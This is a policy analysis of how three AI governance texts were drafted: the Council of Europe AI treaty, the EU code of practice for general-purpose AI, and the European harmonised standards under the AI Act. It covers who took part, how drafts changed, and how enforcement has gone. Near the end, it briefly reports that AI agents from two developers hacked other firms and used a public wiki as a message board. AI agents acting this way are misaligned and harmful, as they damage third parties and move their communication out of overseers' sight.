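Eleven non-member states took part in the drafting alongside the member states. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the rest were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) also counts 68 observers from civil society and industry.

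Some of these observers knew the subject well. An earlier committee studied whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain from 2019 to 2021. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Human Rights Watch and the International Chamber of Commerce among the observers for that period.

Observers could not vote, but they could attend and speak at the full committee's meetings, known as plenaries. In September 2022 the Conference of International NGOs, the International Commission of Jurists and the Istanbul Bar Association commented on the first draft.

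The United States was also formally an observer, but it might one day sign the treaty, and the committee soon decided that only potential signatories could take part in the drafting.

### A drafting group for states only

The exclusion became public in January 2023, but the decision was made at the September 2022 plenary, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023). The committee set up a drafting group of "potential Parties" to the treaty, and the group would report back to the plenary.

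The official reports do not name the state that proposed the rule that excluded civil society. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association, reports in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the United States proposed it and that Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in support. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* relays a Euractiv story that also attributes the proposal to the US government. ICC had no obvious reason to invent this account, because the rule shut out companies as well as campaign groups.

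ICC also wrote that the committee had not formally approved the proposal by consensus at its September meeting, and that the minutes wrongly presented the motion as agreed. The Council of Europe's (2022) list of decisions for that meeting does include the drafting group, but the same secretariat prepared both the list and the minutes.

Six observers protested in a letter to the committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider. They were AlgorithmWatch, the Conference of International NGOs, Homo Digitalis, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. They asked to join the drafting group or, failing that, to attend without speaking. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) records that four member states at the January plenary supported letting them observe more closely. ICC names Slovenia and Austria among the sympathetic delegations.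 The UK and the EU then suggested keeping the rule, and the other countries agreed.

Schneider defended the exclusion essentially as custom, citing "long-established practices of intergovernmental cooperation". He said the organisation did involve outsiders in treaty negotiations, but that this did not entitle them to attend every discussion. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* points out that the custom was not uniform, since civil society had taken part when the organisation modernised its privacy convention. Confidentiality was probably also a motive, as some delegations had wanted in September to publish a description of the draft only after agreeing on its main elements.

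These observers were excluded from the drafting sessions but kept some access, whereas the groups in the US facial recognition talks had walked out. Schneider promised a plenary before and after each drafting session. Observers could propose wording at the first plenary, and within days of the drafting session they would receive the new text with reasons for the changes. They could then comment in writing and at the next plenary. But they could not hear the states bargain or answer an objection when a delegate raised it. The draft that the committee released in December 2023 lists rival options but not the states that supported them.

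At the same January meeting, the committee admitted four more observers, including the European consumer organisation BEUC.

### Five versions of the text

Schneider prepared the first two drafts with the secretariat. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), a restricted document dated 30 June, was leaked. Its *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) followed on 6 January. The drafting group took up the treaty's final clauses, on matters such as how states join, only at its meeting that month. Closed drafting therefore cannot have caused the changes between the first two drafts, although both states and observers had commented in between.

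In July, after the states had completed a first reading of his text, Schneider issued the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft* (2023). An asterisk marks most of its substantive articles as his own proposals that the committee had not yet discussed. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from December, records the result of a second reading. The organisation's foreign ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

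| Text | Private companies | National security | Prohibited uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered, like public bodies | Exempts only national defence | Bans listed uses |
| January 2023 | Covered, like public bodies | Exempts only national defence | No list; states must make bans possible |
| July 2023 | No distinction between public and private | Allows exceptions to the principles that existing law already permits | States must create a way to impose bans "or other appropriate measures" |
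| December 2023 | Three rival options | Four rival options, plus a defence exemption | As in July, but not agreed |
| Treaty, May 2024 | Each state chooses how to address the risks | States need not apply the treaty; defence is outside it | States must assess whether a ban is needed |

### Private companies

In an open letter, observers asked the negotiating states to make the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally. ARTICLE 19 published the letter as *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, and its signatories included Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the Conference of International NGOs.

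Some delegations argued for a focus on the public sector as early as September 2022. By June 2023 the United States was leading a push to exclude private companies, according to *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, a Euractiv article. The US proposed letting each country opt in to covering them, which the EU opposed. The dispute stalled the talks in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK had threatened not to sign. The treaty was close to collapse when the final round began that March, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*.

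Article 3 of the treaty contains the compromise (Council of Europe, 2024). States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, states must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each state must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

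A city that hires a firm to screen benefit claims must therefore make sure the firm's system meets the treaty's requirements. If a bank uses similar software to assess loans, its government must address the risks, but the explanatory report allows it to do so through voluntary measures. The treaty's rule for private companies is much weaker than the one in the chair's first draft, but stronger than a complete exclusion or a pure opt-in, because no state may ignore the private sector altogether.

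According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council's own parliamentary assembly regretted that the draft treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", but accepted that the drafters had to accommodate different legal systems.

### National security

In July 2023 civil society groups issued a joint statement asking that the treaty contain no blanket exemptions for national security or defence, as described in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). The open letter repeated the demand.

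Civil society groups had little chance of bringing defence under the treaty. The Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside its remit, and even the chair's first draft exempted it. National security is broader, since it can include domestic surveillance and intelligence work. The first draft let states restrict some individual rights on national security grounds, such as the right to an explanation, but only by law and where "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". It did not let states set aside the whole treaty on those grounds.

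By December 2023 there were four options for the national security exemption. The loosest would have protected any measures a state "determines are necessary" for its security. Another would have excused states from applying the treaty to "essential" security interests if they acted consistently with international law. The adopted text resembles this second option, but it drops the word "essential" and replaces the condition with an "understanding" that states will comply with international law, including human rights law. A lawyer could argue that a state whose spying breaches human rights would have lost the exemption under that option but keeps it under the final text. Ordinary police work is still covered by the treaty unless national security is at stake.

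The drafts do not show who asked for these changes. The requests may not have come from the United States alone, because the EU's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and EU governments are unlikely to have wanted a treaty stricter than their own law.

### The strength of the obligations

On 28 January 2023, AlgorithmWatch and six other observers issued a public statement (AlgorithmWatch, *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*). They urged the states to treat the earlier committee's report as a baseline and strengthen human rights protection from there (Access Now, *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI*, 2023). Schneider's first draft had followed most of that report's ideas, so the draft reasonably approximates what the observers wanted to keep.

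That draft would have banned some social scoring and barred public authorities from using AI with biometrics to identify people, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. These bans were gone by 6 January 2023, three weeks before the observers' statement and before the drafting group had discussed any of the substance. The revised draft instead required states to make it possible to ban some applications. Under the adopted treaty, states only have to assess whether a ban is needed for uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

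The right to human review stayed in the drafts a little longer. Both early drafts by the chair, Schneider, gave people a right to have a human review certain decisions made or substantially informed by AI. By July 2023, after the states' first reading, he had replaced it with "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" under existing law. The treaty keeps similar wording.

Many of the remaining articles oblige states to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the explanatory report, a state's existing laws may be enough, and the treaty creates no new human rights. This is close to what some delegations requested in September 2022, when they warned against burdening innovation, duplicating human rights law and making individual provisions too binding.

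The states also added to the text. The treaty obliges them to have adequate transparency requirements that cover identifying AI-generated content, which neither of the chair's first two drafts mentioned.

### Signatures and ratification

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU, the UK and the United States were among the first to sign, as *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reported. Israel signed the same day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The five countries that had reportedly threatened to stay out all signed.

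A signature alone does not bind a state to the treaty. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. The European Commission (2025) proposed that the EU ratify the treaty. The Council of Europe's treaty office publishes the current list of ratifications.

Ratification may not change much for companies. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect.

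### Did the exclusion weaken the treaty?

The exclusion probably did not decide the clause on companies. Some delegations had already argued for a focus on the public sector at the September 2022 plenary, with observers present and months before the drafting group took up its first chapter. The press had reported the American position by June 2023, and the criticism that followed did not persuade the United States to accept equal coverage of the public and private sectors. Its threat not to sign would have been just as strong if AlgorithmWatch had been present during drafting. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* likewise traces the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

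The threat resembles the advertisers' power over Do Not Track. A treaty without the United States would have left out the home of most leading AI developers, and the committee wanted wide membership. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* reports that the broadest possible acceptance was already an aim during the drafting. Member states could legally have adopted a stricter text without the Americans, but they preferred a weaker treaty with more signatures. The UK, a member state, reportedly also sided with the Americans.

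Companies had no more right to join the drafting group than campaign groups did, yet the final clause on private actors presumably suits many of them. If enough governments already shared the companies' view, they did not need to take part in the drafting.

Still, closed drafting could have had an effect. Four member states had spoken up for the observers in January 2023. Such governments might have found it harder to trade away a clause in front of the people who had asked for it. Observers could also have suggested a compromise during the bargaining, when it would have been easier to adopt than after about 50 governments had agreed on a text.

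If observers lost anything in the text by being excluded, they probably lost it in the clauses that no government is known to have made a condition of signing, such as the right to human review. The December 2023 draft contained two others, protection for whistleblowers (still in brackets) and a duty to preserve health (not in brackets). Neither became an article of the treaty. However, a state may have firmly opposed these clauses in private.

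Minutes of the drafting sessions that named each speaker would help settle this. If the governments that opposed a clause in March 2024 had already opposed it in September 2022, excluding observers made little difference to their positions. If some had supported it in plenary and abandoned it in the drafting group, the observers' absence becomes a much more likely cause. Comparing the observers' written proposals with the reasons Schneider promised to circulate with each new text would show whether the states considered and rejected an idea or never discussed it.

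Civil society helped to draft the privacy convention, but its negotiators also faced no American threat to stay out over the treatment of private companies. Either difference from the AI treaty could explain a stronger text. A closer comparison would be a treaty on which the United States made similar demands with campaign groups present at the negotiations.

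## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

While governments were negotiating the Council of Europe treaty, the EU was finishing its AI Act. The Act gives developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini, a short list of duties and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals, including campaign groups, developers, publishers and academics, signed up to comment on drafts of the code, but none had a vote. Thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the text and decided which comments to adopt.

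### Why a developer would sign

Under the Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

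The code turns these duties into specific commitments. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers, and the third chapter, on safety and security, is for those with the most advanced models.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the code, which it said would give them more predictability and less paperwork. Under the Act, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But following the code, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not create a presumption of compliance.

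Without an agreed code, developers would have had only the Act's broadly worded duties to follow. The Commission could also have written detailed rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. These consequences are close to the "penalty default" that Kaminski found missing from NTIA's talks.

Developers still had some leverage, because the Commission wanted their signatures. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, quotes a civil society representative as saying, "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke". Campaign groups lacked this leverage because they would not be signing the Code.

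### Thirteen drafters

The AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces this part of the Act, held a consultation in summer 2024 that drew about 430 submissions. It then set up four working groups, on transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical risk mitigation, and governance inside companies. Five chairs and eight vice-chairs ran them. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and Alexander Peukert, a professor of copyright law.

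The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Participants commented in writing and at meetings after each draft. The chairs did not need a majority or even rough consensus. Unlike the IEEE group that handles comments, they did not have to record what they did with each comment and why.

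The Commission and a board of member states' representatives then had to decide whether the code was adequate. The Commission later took the view that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. If that was correct, the chairs had power similar to that of the take-it-or-leave-it drafter in the twelve-seat committee. But the AI Office had appointed the chairs and ran the process, so it had months to tell them what it would accept.

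The choice of drafters may have mattered as much as the list of participants. Several of the thirteen drafters, including Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, were known for work on severe risks from advanced AI. Safety researchers could therefore help write the safety chapter, while authors' organisations and most rights groups could only submit comments. Safety researchers did not write the text alone, however, as the thirteen also included legal scholars and Schaake, who had long called for tougher regulation of technology companies.

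### Separate workshops for developers

The AI Office also held workshops where developers could talk to the chairs without the other participants present. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that this gave large technology companies privileged access. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, and about 350 other organisations had no access.

The other participants got working group meetings and crowded plenaries. They had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, where participants could vote on the questions, and the AI Office would normally consider the top ten. During meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen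 and looked people up afterwards to find allies. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group ARTICLE 19 said the organisers told participants there that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission had announced the developer workshops at the start, saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers. That is a reasonable argument for consulting them in detail, since they know what a test would cost, but it does not explain why other participants could not read what the developers had said. According to the two groups' sources, the AI Office had promised to circulate minutes of the workshops but did not.

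In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but the process had no votes, so the headcount indicates little about influence. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

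The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award. The second firm, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which works with several large developers. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Sources told the campaigners that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising hundreds of comments for thirteen drafters can affect which ones the drafters notice, but nobody has shown that a summary left out or distorted a comment. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties were not illegal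 and not necessarily a conflict of interest, but might be problematic from a democratic point of view.

When the two groups published their findings on 30 April 2025, the Commission had not answered their questions. The same day, the European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry. In June, after the public drafting rounds had ended, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the final weeks, when the chairs were finishing the text in private.

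The evidence that developers had better access is therefore fairly strong, though much of it comes from campaigners and their anonymous sources. The drafts can help settle whether that access changed the code.

### What changed between the drafts

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the compulsory list of systemic risks | Optional | Not on the compulsory list, but developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks |
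| Outside evaluation | Independent assessment by outside experts | Required before release, with exceptions | Required before release, with exceptions |
| Datasets obtained from others | Copyright due diligence | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No specific measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibition on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing uses in the developer's terms |

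This section's description of the copyright wording in the second and third drafts relies on a comparison by Corporate Europe Observatory. The group published it before the final code came out, so it does not cover anything the chairs restored or removed in the last round.

### Discrimination and the list of systemic risks

The first draft required developers to treat six kinds of risk as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, AI that automates AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs dropped automated research as a separate item and kept discrimination but limited it to illegal forms.

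Google and Microsoft then asked that developers' consideration of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" become optional. They used identical words in their confidential papers to member states, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained. The chairs made the requested change in the third draft, under which developers would have to consider discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

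The change in the text matches the written request unusually closely. This is much better evidence of industry influence than a complaint about it, but it isn't proof. Both conditions in the third draft echo the Act's definition of systemic risk, so the chairs could have added them on legal advice. The companies also had a respectable legal argument, because a simple model can reject job applicants unfairly just as a powerful one can. But the definition includes fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm. The Act seems to allow either reading, and in March 2025 the chairs chose the one developers preferred.

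Politics may also have influenced the third draft. In February 2025 the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The US government's letter criticising the code, which Euronews (2025) reported at the end of April, came too late to explain the draft.

After that draft, civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen to protest that measures against rights abuses, child sexual abuse material and privacy violations had become voluntary. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also expressed "great concern". The final code partly reversed this change. It requires developers always to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also list other risks their model might pose, taking fundamental rights into account, and assess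 any they identify as systemic. An appendix gives non-discrimination as an example of what to consider.

A developer can no longer skip the search for systemic risks, but it can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. How much this requirement achieves depends on whether the AI Office challenges such conclusions. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks, so officials at least count rights among the risks that developers must address.

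The timing suggests that the protests helped, but the chairs may just have brought the text back into line with the Act, which explicitly mentions fundamental rights. Either way, the developers' better access did not stop the chairs from strengthening the text in the last round.

### Evaluation by outsiders

Safety researchers had long argued that developers should not be the only ones testing their own models, because a company under pressure to launch has a reason to interpret ambiguous results in its own favor. The Act's articles require developers to evaluate models, and its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", so a company could argue that its own tests were enough.

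The chairs went further, and from the first draft they wanted independent experts to assess the most advanced models. By the third draft, they asked for an outside assessment before release. They kept this in the final code, with two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the developer must also give some independent researchers free access for testing, and it may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules and publish what they find.

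The second exception could be large, since few organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Still, outside evaluation stayed in the code, although the Act did not clearly require it and companies opposed it. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's pushback was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

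That difference suggests two possible reasons it survived. Some of the drafters came from the research community that wanted outside evaluation, and the companies may not have opposed it strongly, since several leading developers already let outside groups test their models. Stelling and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft's safety chapter with documents from more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of its measures. This suggests that much of the chapter consisted of practices the more careful developers already said they followed, though the comparison did not test compliance. The code would change little for those companies but would matter more for a developer that had made no such promises.

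### Copyright

In a paper for the Swedish government, BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the code. AI developers train their models on enormous amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. EU law lets them copy material they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website.

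The first two drafts would have required developers to check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that such measures would make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" and so reverse the burden of proof. The third draft reduced the check to a reasonable effort to obtain information, and the final code removed it. A developer that downloads someone else's archive of pirated books must still obey copyright law, but no commitment in the code specifically covers the archive's origin.

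The final copyright chapter contains five measures, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). Developers must have a copyright policy, avoid known piracy sites and content behind technical barriers when crawling the web, identify and respect rights reservations as they crawl, take steps against infringing output, and give rightsholders a way to complain. The measure on rights reservations helped prompt the IETF's AI Preferences group.

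Nina George of the European Writers' Council asked for a title-by-title list of the works used in training. She said that without it, writers could not file complaints or check whether developers respected their opt-outs. Neither the code nor the Commission's separate template for training-data summaries requires such a list.

Developers got more of what they wanted on copyright than on outside evaluation. Their opponents on copyright included publishers and record companies as well as individual writers, so this was partly a dispute between industries, and the developers had workshops with the chairs. But the developers did not get everything they wanted. Google still complained, when it agreed to sign, that parts of the code departed from EU copyright law.

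### Who signed

The day after the code was published, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. On 1 August 2025 the Commission confirmed that companies could use the code to show compliance, and published a list of signatories that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and xAI (MLex (2025)). Twenty-six companies signed, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). No major Chinese developer was among them.

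Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and that its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Google and Microsoft had made the same complaint about the scope of the second draft, yet both signed the final code. Perhaps the changes won them over, or perhaps they were bargaining and would have signed a stricter version. Nobody outside the companies can tell which, and neither could the chairs when they were deciding how much to concede. The code went ahead even though Meta, one of the largest developers, refused to sign. The Commission risked less by losing Meta than the Council of Europe's states would have by losing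 the United States, because Meta still had to obey the Act.

### The dispute over energy data

The AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. If the figure is unknown, they may base it on the computing resources they used. The code makes an exemption for developers who lack the data. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that this exemption broke the law and made the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

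Lagodinsky first asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. He then complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026)). She asked the Commission to address the energy exemption and to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the code by an implementing act, a legal measure that would give the code general validity across the EU.

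The Commission's answer matters beyond energy. If it cannot correct a single clause, a mistake or concession by thirteen appointed drafters stands unless the Commission rejects the entire code, which it would be very unlikely to do over one exemption. Elected politicians would have approved the Act but would have no practical way to correct the text that developers follow day to day.

The inquiry ended on 8 October 2026, when Anjinho encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot amend the code or force the Commission to do so. Separately, the Commission has consulted on how to measure the energy AI models use in training and operation (Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*). An agreed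 method would make it harder for developers to say they could not produce a figure.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine developers during the code's first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, and order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

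The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the Office expects developers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Office now uses the chairs' text to assess even companies that refused to sign it, and the drafters' choices affect Meta, which refused, almost as much as Google, which signed.

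Two of the drafting disputes came up again in these requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave to outside evaluators and what they did with outside safety recommendations. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. It approached developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright, so at least some companies had not changed their conduct by the time the powers took effect.

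OpenAI and Anthropic have come under regulatory scrutiny despite signing the code. In October, the AI Office was looking into both companies after their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked other firms, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so it is less clear whether it covers a model that misbehaves in a developer's own tests before release. By early December, the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations within the month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

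Any investigation could take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have been urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

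One episode could show fairly directly whether the code affects conduct. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The chairs turned this into specific deadlines, including five days for a signatory's first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. On 5 September 2026 OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission said the company had filed an incident report. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. Cornelißen writes that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. If the episode counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the report's date would show whether OpenAI met the deadline it had agreed to.

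## Who sits and who votes on the committee writing the EU's AI standards

The code of practice covers only general-purpose models. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the AI Act relies on harmonised standards. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, is writing them. The committee, JTC 21, has more than 200 registered experts, but only national standards bodies can vote to adopt its drafts. Consumer groups and trade unions have seats that the EU helps fund. Two counts of the experts differ on whether industry has a majority.

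### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

In May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It amended the request in 2025 to match the final Act. Each standard then normally goes through five stages:

1. One of JTC 21's five working groups writes a draft. Experts in these groups speak for themselves or their employers, not for a country.
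2. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body, and the national bodies vote.
3. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the resulting text.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the presumption of compliance.

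National governments and the European Parliament can still object after the fifth stage, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation.

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21. They explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write them or vote. Their comments carry weight because the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. Later that year the Commission listed improvements that the cybersecurity draft needed before it could qualify, and the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This is unusually direct evidence that a participant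 without a vote got a text reopened.

The Act leaves the committee some questions that are only partly technical. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take appropriate steps against it, but it does not define how much bias is acceptable. According to *Standardised bias* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025), standards bodies can either settle such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or seek agreement among people with opposing interests, which may be impossible. A vague standard would be easier to agree on but would give developers little guidance. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could complete every step a standard requires and still sell a system that discriminates.

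### Four countries against twenty-three

To pass a vote at CEN or CENELEC, a proposal needs the support of at least 55% of the national bodies voting yes or no, and the countries in favour must contain at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. Abstentions don't count. The two organisations set these thresholds in their Internal Regulations, which they revise fairly often, so the exact figures are worth checking against the edition in force.

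Suppose the national bodies of all 27 EU countries vote, representing about 450 million people. (CEN and CENELEC also have members outside the EU, including the UK, which this example leaves out.)

| Countries voting against | National bodies in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland | 23 of 27 (85%) | 61% | Fails |
| The 13 smallest countries | 14 of 27 (52%) | About 90% | Fails |
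| The 12 smallest countries | 15 of 27 (56%) | About 92% | Passes |

In the first row, four national bodies defeat a draft that 23 support. Under the ISO/IEC rules, where every participating country's vote counts equally, the same draft would pass easily. A company that wants to block a European standard therefore gains more by persuading the German committee than the Maltese one. Small countries can still block a draft if enough of them vote together.

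Each national body decides how to vote in a "mirror committee" of its own members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, an investigation from early 2025, examined three countries that publish information about their committees' members. Companies' representatives made up 56% of the French committee, 50% of the British and 58% of the Dutch, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Civil society groups supplied 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British ones. These figures are a better guide to the eventual votes than a count of JTC 21's experts, but they cover only three countries, and a mirror committee is supposed to reach consensus, so an industry majority can't simply outvote the rest.

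### Funded seats without a vote

EU law recognises four organisations that speak for interests which standards bodies have tended to neglect. Regulation 1025/2012, the current law on standardisation, lists the criteria for them in its third annex, so officials call them "Annex III organisations". The European Commission gave the Ombudsman these details:

| Organisation | Speaks for | Average EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
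|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Convenes working group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group |

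The grants have to pay for each organisation's work on all standards, not only those for AI. According to the Commission, they cover most of the organisations' costs. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies usually have more resources than non-profits, even when the non-profits use everything they have. A participant from a non-profit said that just getting access to the documents had taken nine months.

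None of the four has a vote, but some of their posts may matter more than a vote. SBS is convenor of Working group 2, which is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (how a developer shows that its system meets the rules), so it runs the meetings where experts agree on the wording. However, SBS's post does not necessarily help consumers, because a small software firm may want a standard that is cheap to follow, while a consumer group wants one that is hard to evade.

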